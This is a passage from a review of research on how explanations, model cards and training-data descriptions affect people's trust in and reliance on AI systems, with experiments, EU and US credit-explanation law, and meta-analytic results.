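Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the AI systems that cited clues may have been better, or the questions easier. Players also judged explanations partly by superficial features such as quotations, whose presence was a good predictor of which explanation they would choose. Coherent reasoning was a better predictor of whether the AI was right. When teams revised an answer, they gave agreement between the AI systems as their reason in 55% of cases and an explanation in only 4%.

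The information users can see about a case may matter as much as the explanation. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI system that gave no explanation, importance scores for each feature, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single value, such as an income of €45,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as an income from €43,000 to €50,000.

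When participants could see the AI's prediction, only those shown interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than those given no explanation. Later, participants chose whether to leave each estimate to the AI or make it themselves. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group with no explanation when all ten features of the house were visible, but the groups did not differ when the researchers hid three of them.

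This fits the idea that people use an explanation by comparing it with the case in front of them, but it doesn't show that they learned when to distrust the AI. People generally made larger errors on their own than the AI did, so relying on it more was sensible on average, even if they couldn't spot its mistakes. The advantage of intervals is also uncertain, because the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant.

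People may not check an AI system's output even when they have something to check it against. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40 percentage points too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score.

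When a score was wrong, the chart explaining it was wrong too. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV on the same page gave an above-average grade. Participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants without them, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected such contradictions to alert people. The charts made no difference to how closely people followed accurate scores. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the explanations made decisions worse even though the design favoured them.

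The charts may have failed because they did not make checking the scores easier. Participants could already read the CV and form their own opinion, and comparing it with five bars was extra work. A contradiction between a bar and a CV is also weaker evidence of an error than a path that goes through a wall, since people can disagree about how much a grade should count. Participants did move their ratings an average of 27 points away from the wrong scores, so many of them noticed a problem. They also reported understanding the system better with the charts, which may have made the wrong scores seem more reasonable.

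In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who saw explanations opened fewer of the documents behind the AI's verdicts, but they did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. When the verdict was wrong, participants used it in 36% of cases without an explanation, 39% with reasons for the verdict, and 32% with reasons for the system's certainty or doubt. Participants could also choose to do more research, which made it easier to be cautious than it often is at work.

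Participants who trusted the system more reported using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). One participant who did not trust it wrote of having "had to check what it claimed". The correlations are modest, and they do not show whether trust led people to check less or checking led them to trust less. But if trust does reduce checking, an explanation that raises trust could reduce the checking that makes explanations useful.

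The errors the loan officer can find with an explanation depend on what is in the file. If the explanation lists debts of €30,000 as the main reason for a low score and the file contains a recent statement showing €3,000, the officer can quickly correct the mistake. The applicant, who knows the true figure, could do so even faster. If the debts are correct but the model gives them too much weight, neither of them can detect the error from the explanation alone. They would need to know how often similar borrowers had repaid, which the explanation does not show.

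## Experiments that show users a model card or a description of the training data

A model card or a description of the training data could give a loan officer some of the information that an explanation of one score leaves out, but researchers have seldom tested these documents on lay users. Most existing experiments use short, invented descriptions and measure trust by questionnaire, so they provide more evidence about people's reactions than about the quality of their decisions.

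### Training data in questions and answers

Datasheets describe datasets for developers. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) rewrote them as questions and answers for ordinary users, who could open five categories on screen: data collection, the people the data covered, recommended uses, potential issues and general information.

The researchers first interviewed 17 people about an early version. Nine had not known that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one assumed a computer program must be fair because computers are accurate. Three found the answers too shallow, so the researchers added detail. They also removed the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants had understood but not found very useful.

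In a second study, 27 people read about the data behind four imaginary systems. The data for two of them, a system for bail decisions and one for recognising facial expressions, had obvious problems, such as small samples and very unequal numbers of men and women. The data for the other two, which handled university admissions and recognised speakers by their voices, were fairly balanced. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with flawed data (p < 0.001). Participants also rated the systems with balanced data as fairer. The answers of participants with experience of machine learning did not differ significantly from those of the others.

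In interviews, 22 of the 27 people said their trust had changed because of what the descriptions contained. One called a 3.7% margin of error "unacceptable" for facial recognition, and another thought the results would have seemed more reliable without the description. The other five trusted the systems more just because a description existed, which they took as a sign of openness.

A data description should lead users to trust a system more when its data is good and less when its data is flawed. In this study, however, the flawed data always belonged to the same two systems. People may distrust an AI system that advises on bail whatever its data, so the kind of system could explain part of the gap in trust. The study also had no group without a description, so it can't show whether a good description raises trust above what it would have been without one.

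The participants were also unusually attentive, spending an average of 31 minutes on the four descriptions and questionnaires. One of the categories they could open listed the data's known problems. Most participants said they would not need such a description for low-stakes systems, such as video recommendations.

### A promise of information

People in a larger experiment reacted the same way as those five participants, though none of them saw any information about the data. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to rate imaginary procedures for setting a prison sentence or planning a customer's meals. Each description stated whether information about the source and amount of the training data, and about the model's accuracy, would be available.

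Procedures that came with the promise scored 2.4 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.0 for those without it. The researchers also varied six other features, including whether people could inspect the model's reasoning and whether a human made the final decision, and none had a larger effect on trustworthiness than the promise.

Part of the gap may exist because the refusal lowered trust rather than because the promise raised it. One participant wrote of the missing information, "It makes me think they are hiding something." Users of real systems usually see neither a promise nor an outright refusal, and the experiment had no group that was told nothing on the subject.

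The trustworthiness score also included a question about whether the decision maker needed more information about training and testing, which nearly repeats the difference between the two versions. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because a separate score without that question, for how much people liked the procedure and felt confident in it, rose from 1.9 to 2.4.

### Correct and incorrect labels

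Researchers at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) have tested a more direct approach: showing users examples of the training data. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) had 430 people visit a website that supposedly used AI to recognise emotions in photographs. The site showed them a sample of the training photographs, with labels supposedly given by volunteers. In one version every label was correct, and in the other version half of the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half of the sad faces "happy".

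About a third of the participants then saw the AI classify two white and two Black faces correctly. Another third saw it classify both white faces correctly and both Black faces wrongly. The rest saw no results.

Correct labels raised the credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. Chen and Sundar estimated the resulting increase in trust in the AI by multiplying this rise by the increase in trust associated with each extra point of credibility.

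| Kind of trust | Rise in credibility | Trust per point of credibility | Estimated rise in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is competent and reliable | 3.15 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Emotional trust | 3.15 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| Willingness to act on the AI's output | 3.15 | 0.63 | 1.97 |

Only the first number in each row comes from random assignment. Participants were not randomly assigned beliefs about the data, so the second number may partly reflect a general tendency among trusting people to give high ratings. The labels had no significant effect on trust except through credibility.

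Seeing the AI make mistakes changed the result for one kind of trust, which was trust in its competence. Among participants who saw no results, those who found the data credible rated the AI's competence at about 5.6 out of 7, and those who did not rated it at about 3.4. Participants who had watched the AI misread both Black faces judged it on that better evidence, rating its competence at about 3.6 however credible they found the data.

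Emotional trust and willingness to act on the AI's output rose with the credibility of the data, even after the biased results. Chen and Sundar warn that good labels could therefore lead people to trust a biased system too much. The study measured willingness with three questionnaire items, so it does not show that anyone would have followed a wrong answer.

Errors are also much easier to notice when half the labels are wrong than in a typical dataset. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each user sees 20 examples picked at random. About 36% of users (0.95²⁰) would then see only correct labels. If the company picked the examples itself, it could show every user only correct labels.

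### Patterns that most users miss

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports a Penn State experiment in which 597 people used an AI system, some after seeing signs of racial diversity among the people in the training data or among those who had labelled it. People who saw either sign tended to expect the system to be fairer and to trust it more. Chen and Sundar cite earlier work by Chen in which people who expected a system to be fair trusted it more even after it had produced biased results.

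A model trained on data that includes every group can still be unfair, because it can learn something false about one of them. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen, Sundar and Jang, tested whether users notice this in three experiments with a total of 769 participants and 12 versions of an emotion-recognition system. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the designs of the experiments.

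| Experiment | Training photographs | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| First | Race linked to emotion, with white faces as happy and Black faces as sad | Mostly white |
| Second | Some races missing, for example only white faces for both emotions | Mostly white |
| Third | Five versions: happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, all white, all Black, or no link between race and emotion | Equal numbers of Black and white people |

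Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias when they looked at the training data. They generally saw bias only when the system performed worse on Black faces. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

The researchers asked whether the AI system treated every racial group equally. Some participants may therefore have noticed that all the happy faces were white without realising that a model would learn to associate being white with being happy. A clearer display of the data would help people who missed the pattern, but those who saw it and drew no conclusion would need an explanation of its consequences.

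The form of the description probably matters too. In Anik and Bunt's study, 12 of the 27 participants said that the charts of who was in the data gave them a clear picture of possible biases. A chart shows the share of each group, which a user looking at photographs would have to work out by counting. Users can spot a wrong label in a single photograph, but they have to compare many to see a link between race and emotion.

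Ordinary charts can miss such a link too. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 faces.

| | White faces | Black faces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Unhappy | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Separate charts of race and emotion would each show an even split and reassure a careful reader, even though the data are very poorly suited to recognising emotions. Only a table of emotion by race would show the problem, and whoever writes the description has to know that this combination matters.

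Simpler facts about training data seem easier to use. In *Testing the effectiveness of using psychology-intuitive information to promote responsible AI*, Antonicelli, Balagué and Safra report five studies with more than 1,000 participants in total. They chose information that is technically important and that people can interpret intuitively. Telling people about the quantity and quality of the training data could bring their view of an algorithm closer to its actual reliability.

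This is compatible with the Penn State results. Most people can guess that more and cleaner data make a better model, while few would think to check whether race and emotion are linked. But intuition about quantity can also mislead. The bank in the earlier example had repayment records for 200,000 borrowers but none for the applicants it had refused.

### When a description reassures the wrong people

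Users who cannot spot the flaws in a data set may respond to its description as they would to a description of good data. The description can still raise their trust, because it suggests that the company is open. Whether it does more good than harm then depends on how many readers find the flaws.

Suppose 60 out of 100 loan officers would trust a certain scoring model if they knew nothing about its data. A description reassures ten more just by existing. Anyone who discovers a serious flaw stops trusting the model. If a share *s* of all readers discovers it, whether or not they trusted the model before, the number who still trust it is

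70 × (1 − *s*).

| Share of readers who find the flaw | Officers who trust the flawed model |
|---|---|
| No description | 60 |
| 0% | 70 |
| 5% | 66.5 |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 60 |
| 50% | 35 |

With these invented figures, the description reduces misplaced trust only if more than one reader in seven finds the flaw. If fewer do, readers trust the flawed model more than they would with no description. The experiments show that some people trust a system more because a description exists and that many miss serious flaws, but nobody has measured the two effects together for a real document.

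A description of the training data, like a system card, can also help users who never read it, if someone more expert does. Anik and Bunt suggest that journalists and people who buy AI systems for organisations could also read these descriptions.

### Short cards and long ones

Model cards cover more than descriptions of the training data do, so their length is a bigger problem for lay readers. Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023) tested a shorter and a longer card on non-experts in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that study found the longer card harder to understand, but that the shorter one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company that chose a card for its effect on trust could therefore choose the one that users understand less well.

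Bogucka and colleagues tested a card they designed to describe an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks, the steps taken against those risks, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, and where to report problems. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each used either the card or a full impact assessment report to write an email for or against a proposed AI system.

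People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails in all three groups. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a trust rating, because participants had to use the information. But the study compared the card with a long report, so it doesn't show whether the card is better than no document. People can also write a good email in support of the wrong decision.

A card's design can also influence readers, whatever facts the card contains. Bogucka and colleagues review earlier research which found that red makes a risk seem greater, so the choice of colour can push readers towards a conclusion. The research also found that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

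### What raises patients' trust in a label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues measured how individual items on a label affected trust. They asked 340 US patients to imagine that their health care provider had recommended a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Participants compared 16 pairs of labels and chose the device they would trust more in each pair.

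| Difference between the labels | Rise in the chance that patients trust the device (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned, or not | 19.3 |
| High accuracy, or low | 16.6 |
| Oversight by a health care provider mentioned, or not | 15.5 |
| Benefit over usual care mentioned, or not | 14.1 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing, or have to opt out | 9.0 |
| Endorsement by medical experts mentioned, or not | 7.3 |
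| External validation, or internal | 2.8 |
| Checks for faults before problems arise, or after | 0.1 (not significant) |

None of the eight items described the training data, though the one on validation came closest. External validation normally means testing a model on data from a different source than its training data, which gives some indication of whether it will work for new kinds of patients. The validation item added only 2.8 points, and it had no significant effect on trust in a second experiment, in which the same patients rated four labels one at a time.

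Zhu and colleagues suggest that patients found validation too abstract to connect with their own care. Phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may also have reassured them regardless of which kind of validation the label described. A general endorsement by experts raised trust by more than twice as much as external validation did, although external validation is arguably better evidence that a device will work for a new patient.

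The largest figures need some caution because a patient who compares a label that mentions regulatory approval with one that doesn't may conclude that the second device failed to get it. On a real label, the omission might only mean that the company ran out of space.

The device was also imaginary, so the experiment can't show whether the added trust was deserved. In the second experiment, mentioning regulatory approval reduced the odds that patients would want a second opinion by 37%, and mentioning a provider's oversight reduced them by 25%. Skipping a second opinion saves effort if the device is good, but if the regulator has missed a fault, the patient loses one of the chances to discover it.

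Even these short labels had a larger effect on patients who were good at reading health information. Regulatory approval raised their trust by 25 points, compared with 14 for other patients, and high accuracy raised it by 22 points, compared with 11. So people who find such information hard to read are still at some disadvantage when a label replaces a long document.

### What an expert's rating could add

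A rating would spare users from examining the data themselves. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes labels for AI models that its researchers designed to imitate the EU's energy label for household appliances, which lets buyers compare fridges without knowing how a compressor works.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea most directly, using a simulated market. Participants did tasks such as judging whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One group knew nothing about the individual systems. Another saw an accuracy score for each, and a third also saw a data quality score, which indicated how well the system would perform on new cases.

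The accuracy score alone helped people avoid poor systems and improved their results enough to offset a doubling in the number of such systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market. People did not delegate more decisions than before, but they delegated them to better systems. This is close to calibrated reliance, which can't be inferred from a rise in trust alone.

Seeing both scores, which accurately described the systems' quality, helped participants avoid the poor systems but did not make them confident enough to use the good ones fully. The good systems were right 90% of the time, but participants delegated only about 58% of their decisions and lost about 20% on average compared with delegating everything.

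The scores in this experiment were true because the researchers controlled the systems. Erlei and colleagues note that suppliers in a real market have reasons to publish favourable information and hide the rest. An independent rater would need access to private training data and test results, and users would need to know what the rating covers.

A single grade also hides differences between groups, as an overall accuracy figure does. A short written finding, such as "One score in four is wrong for applicants under 25," would be more useful to the loan officer. For the photographs, an expert could write that every unhappy face in the training data is Black, and that the system may therefore misread Black people's expressions. Many participants in the Penn State experiments may have failed to draw that conclusion themselves.

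There is some evidence that people act on warnings. In three experiments with medical decisions, warning people about an AI system's possible errors made them less likely to adopt its bias (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). With a more specific warning, the loan officer would also know which applications to check.

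## What users ask for and what happens in real use

In most experiments, researchers decide what information people see. When interviewers ask lay users what they want to know about an AI system, many start with how often it is right. People who work with a system value explanations of single outputs. However, the professionals in one in-depth study trusted an AI more when it came with explanations, but did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

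### What lay users ask for

In 2019, Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical training in AI. Participants imagined using AI to price their house, estimate their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds. They first described what they would want to know, then chose and ranked cards that each showed one kind of information, such as the system's accuracy or a feature attribution.

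When deciding whether to trust a system, most participants asked how accurate it had been in tests. One said that without medical training they couldn't judge an AI's reasoning about diabetes, so knowing its accuracy would be enough. Others wanted to try the system themselves, for instance by driving a car instead of watching a video of it. The next most frequent request was for the features behind a decision.

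Some participants also asked how much data the developer had used. One thought of the data as the AI's experience and believed that more data made the AI more trustworthy. This is reasonable up to a point, but a large dataset can still leave out whole groups of people. When participants thought about bias, they asked whether the data included people like them, which is a better question. But some misread the training data card, a chart of how often each outcome occurred, even after the researchers had explained it.

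Feature attributions were easy to read, and participants chose them on 143 of 248 occasions, but some drew conclusions that the charts could not support. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym. As in the simulation of subscription renewals, the attribution described the model and was not evidence of what would improve anyone's health.

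The demand for explanations also depended on whether participants agreed with the AI's prediction. Those who agreed sometimes wanted no explanation, while those who disagreed wanted one so that they could check the prediction. This fits Kizilcec's results with disappointed learners.

Several participants looked outside the system for reassurance, to the company's reputation, other people's reviews or a health authority's approval. The patients in the smartwatch experiment likewise responded most strongly to regulatory approval.

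These interviews are better evidence of what people ask for than of what helps them. The systems were imaginary and the cards contained placeholder content, so nobody could find out whether a card they liked would have exposed a mistake. The 32 participants volunteered after seeing posters and online notices, so their answers can't show how common each request is among the public.

### What readers want from a model card

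A model card could supply the accuracy figures that lay users ask for first, but it usually presents them in technical language. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they looked at standard and interactive cards. Ten were experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics, and the other 20 were analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in them.

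The experts looked at a card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative. One called the standard version "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's clients would need. Another compared it to the summary of an academic paper. Several mentioned jargon, although one thought that even well-presented definitions would help little unless the card also explained why a result mattered. For example, a loan officer who read a definition of "recall" would still not know what to do if the model's recall was low.

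Crisan and colleagues proposed a model card that readers could use to test the model. They could type in their own sentences, upload their own data and see results for groups of their choice. A loan officer could similarly enter old applications and compare the scores with what the borrowers later repaid. Users who want to try a system before trusting it could then do so, and they might find errors that the developer had not thought to report.

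Other readers found this kind of card hard to use. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, eight people with backgrounds relevant to machine learning compared three card formats. They included two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Most felt overwhelmed by an interactive card from Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, and several suggested offering it to advanced readers alongside a basic card. They described the plain version as concise and readable.

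The eight respondents most often asked what task a model was for. They ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they would read first. They also found the sections on uses, limitations and risks the hardest to write, which may help explain why so few of the cards in the large audit of the site had a section on limitations.

There seems to be less demand for tools that trace an output to particular training data. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten practitioners, who generally did not know these tools and so did not use them. They often considered data quality the most important factor in a model's performance, but developers relied mainly on their own experience to select data. The study also found that end users were open to explanations based on training data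 but did not necessarily consider them a priority. People are unlikely to ask for tools they don't know about, so the lack of demand doesn't show that the tools would be useless to them.

### Explanations at work in sleep medicine

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) observed eight people who score sleep recordings for a living. As in their jobs, the participants looked for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. They worked remotely on recorded data, so their scores did not affect any patient's treatment.

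Each participant used an AI system that marked likely arousals. In two sessions they had its help from the start, and in two others they scored a recording by hand before checking their work against the AI's marks. One session of each kind included explanations, which showed the AI's confidence, the confidence required to mark an arousal, and which signals, such as brain activity or breathing, had contributed most.

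| | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–10) | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Usefulness (1–10) | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Confidence while working with the AI (1–10) | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Ease of checking its output (1–10) | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Median time, AI from the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Median time, manual scoring and AI check | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |

Participants rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, between their ratings of trust in the AI with and without explanations. One participant said that work went much faster with explanations. This participant was 1.5 times faster when the AI helped from the start, but took about twice as long when checking finished work. The study required everyone to engage with the explanations, which accounts for part of the extra time in the table. It also means the study can't show how often scorers would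 open the explanations on an ordinary working day.

It is hard to tell whether the added trust was deserved, because experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal. Kraft and colleagues therefore used two standards. One combined the judgements of nine scorers, including the eight participants. The other was the original clinical scoring, which came from the dataset that the researchers had used to train the AI. The F1 score in the next table combines the share of arousals that a scorer found with the share of their marks that were right. A perfect score is 1.

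| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers after checking with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined judgement of nine scorers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Original clinical scoring | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The AI's help did not improve participants' scores against the combined standard. They found more arousals but also added more false ones, and they rarely deleted a mark. Their scores improved considerably against the original clinical standard, which suggests that the AI moved them towards the scoring style it had learned. A laboratory that wanted its staff to score alike might welcome this, but it is not evidence that participants became better at recognising arousals.

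The main result in favour of explanations is also uncertain. When participants checked finished work, their F1 score was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. Divided by the AI's own score on the same recording, their score was about 30% higher with explanations. But each session used a different recording, and the AI did worse on the one with explanations (0.66) than on the one without (0.75), so the recordings may account for some of the difference. When participants had the AI's help from the start, their F1 score was 0.54 with explanations and 0.58 without.

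One participant trusted the AI much more than its results justified. This scorer wrote "95% correctly marked", but on the two recordings scored by hand first, only 35% of the AI's marks were right by the combined standard, and 62% by the original clinical standard. The remark is more accurate if it meant that the AI had found 95% of the arousals, since it found 96% by the combined standard. After checking with the AI, the scorer found 75 of the 76 arousals in the combined standard, up from 56, but the scorer's false marks rose from 156 to 236.

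In one session, the same scorer looked only at the moments the AI had marked, skipped the rest of the recording and finished in five minutes. The AI gave no explanations in that session, so they can't have prompted the shortcut directly, though trust built up in earlier sessions may have contributed. The scorer got the best result of the eight participants in that session, judged against the number of arousals in the original clinical scoring. A user can therefore do well by trusting an AI that happens to suit the case, without having learned when to doubt it.

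Six participants preferred explanations with a medium level of detail, two preferred detailed ones, and none wanted brief ones. They rated explanations of individual marks (8.4) above general statistics on which signals the AI used (7.1). All of them described the explanations as completely understandable, and seven would use the system as it was or with small changes.

Eight people are too few to show how clinicians in general respond to explanations, and those who took part may have been unusually open to AI. Many experts declined, mainly because they feared AI would replace them or did not want to disclose their expertise. Kraft and colleagues also cite a finding by Gaube and others that clinicians may express doubts about AI advice and still rely on it. A hospital that only asked its staff whether they trusted a system could miss such over-reliance.

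### Trust in whoever built the system

People can also trust a tool because of who made it. In *eRollin' On Green*, Cech and Wagner (2019) worked with residents of a Vienna neighbourhood on a digital tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. According to Atf and Lewis, participants valued the detailed explanations of the data, the calculations and their limits, but the explanations hardly affected their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

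The source of a footprint is a sensible clue to its accuracy when users can't check the calculation, since a company may have a reason to flatter its customers. But researchers with good intentions can also get a footprint wrong.

Users of similar tools do ask how the figures are produced. Meurer, Lawo and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 people who had used feedback on the environmental effects of their travel, and concluded that future tools should better explain how they measure sustainable travel. The two results are compatible, because people may want an explanation and appreciate having one without changing what they do.

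*EnRoute* (2026) reports that a short tutorial and in-app explanations were associated with greater clarity, trust and engagement with the app's "Sustainability Coefficient", a score for clothing and travel choices. Users reported their own trust, so the results may overstate it. Nobody had yet tested whether the weights in the score were right, so the explanations may have made people more comfortable with an unproven score.

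### What European law requires

Applicants refused by a lender can't choose what explanation they get, but the law can set a minimum. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

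The agency told her that it had given certain personal and social data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. The explanation she received was therefore thin and apparently false.

The court found that EU data protection law gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

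European law therefore accepts a partial explanation, and even requires some selection, as long as the explanation is true and helps people challenge the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

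The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It might not cover a refusal that a loan officer had properly considered. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### What American refusal notices must contain

American law focuses on the reasons for an individual credit refusal. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders that use AI or other complex models may not rely on the checklist in a sample refusal notice if its reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit. The checklist has 23 reasons and one open-ended option, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence*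 (2023).

A lender cannot just choose the closest reason on the list if that reason is inaccurate, according to the circular as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* repeats the guidance's example of a model that refuses applicants because of their profession, where "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason. An applicant who read it might look for a better-paid job in the same profession and be refused again.

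Specific reasons matter more when a model is complex, because it can use data from outside the application, which applicants may not expect. The CFPB has since archived the circular, which only interpreted an existing rule.

The earlier loan example shows how the two standards differ. An applicant with a high income and high debt scored 60, two points short of approval. The table gives the likely result if the bank sent each of these statements.

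| Statement to the applicant | European standard | American standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Our assessment did not support approval." | Fails | Fails |
| "The system compares your income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers." | Probably fails, because it does not explain the result | Fails, because it gives no reason for this refusal |
| "Your debts were too high for your income." | Probably fails on its own, because it does not explain how the bank used the data | Passes if this was the main reason |
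| "We scored your income and debts. Your debts lowered the score. With low debt, we would have approved the loan." | Probably passes | Passes if this was the main reason |
| The complete formula of a complex model | Fails | Fails, because it does not state the main reasons |

A high-level explanation is therefore probably not enough under either standard, even if it raises the applicant's trust. Both standards also require the stated reason to be true, but the reason a feature attribution gives for this refusal changes with the baseline. Neither "actually applied" nor "principal reason" specifies which baseline a bank should use.

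Applicants also have few ways to check what a lender tells them. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the national court proposed giving the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to test whether the agency's account was consistent. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that considers such information a trade secret, or other people's protected data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

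## What pooled studies find and why single studies differ

Averaged over many studies, explanations are linked to slightly higher trust, but they make people's decisions only very slightly more accurate than the AI's advice alone does. Single studies can still find opposite effects because they measured different outcomes and used tasks that differed in how much explanations could help.

### How a meta-analysis works

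A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) lists the steps: researchers search the literature, screen the articles, extract the data, combine the effects and judge how certain the result is. Because studies use different scales, researchers first convert each result to a common unit. For an experiment with two groups, this is usually the standardised difference:

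(mean with explanations − mean without explanations) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores are spread. An effect of 0.5 means that the two averages differ by half of it.

Take three invented experiments on loan officers.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.40 |
| Second | 200 | −0.10 |
| Third | 400 | 0.10 |

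Larger experiments are more precise, so they get more weight in the pooled average. Weighting each effect by the number of participants gives (40 − 20 + 40) / 700 = 0.09, while a plain average gives 0.13.

Chance alone would make the three results differ a little. Variation beyond that is called heterogeneity, and the statistic I² estimates its share of the total variation, about 53% here. When heterogeneity is high, researchers usually assume that the true effect varies from study to study. Their calculation then gives small experiments somewhat more weight. In this example, that raises the average to 0.10, which may not describe any of the three experiments well.

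### The link with trust

Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.20 between explainability and trust across their 90 studies. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 3.6% to 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and weak in the text. Weak is the better description, since by a common convention a moderate correlation starts at about 0.3.

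If both measures followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 users who found a system more explainable than average would also trust it more than average. With no correlation, the figure would be 50.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that trust was more closely associated with perceived accuracy than with understanding. The survey relied on self-reports from one point in time, so it can't show what caused users' trust, but its finding is consistent with the interviews in which lay users asked about accuracy first.

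Systematic reviews collect studies by a fixed procedure, but many of them count results instead of averaging them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) covers ten studies of practising clinicians published up to March 2023. In five of them, explanations increased trust, and in three they had no significant effect. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were.

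A newer review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), is more positive. It reports that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. This count gives a study of five doctors as much weight as a study of 100, and it doesn't show how large the increases were. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and about 60% had a high risk of bias, which here means weak methods, a very small sample or both.

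Results are mixed outside medicine too. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) covers 20 papers on explainability. Heatmaps increased trust in some complex visual tasks, but in some studies explanations did not improve trust. Showing several kinds of explanation at once increased mental effort.

### The effect on decisions

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between set answers, such as whether a review was genuine.

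| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4,589 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 |

If loan officers each judged 100 applications, and the number they got right had a standard deviation of 10, AI advice with explanations would give each officer about five more correct decisions than no help. Adding explanations to advice they already had would give them about one more (interval 0.1 to 1.6). If scores followed a bell curve, an officer who got advice with explanations would outscore one who got advice alone about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

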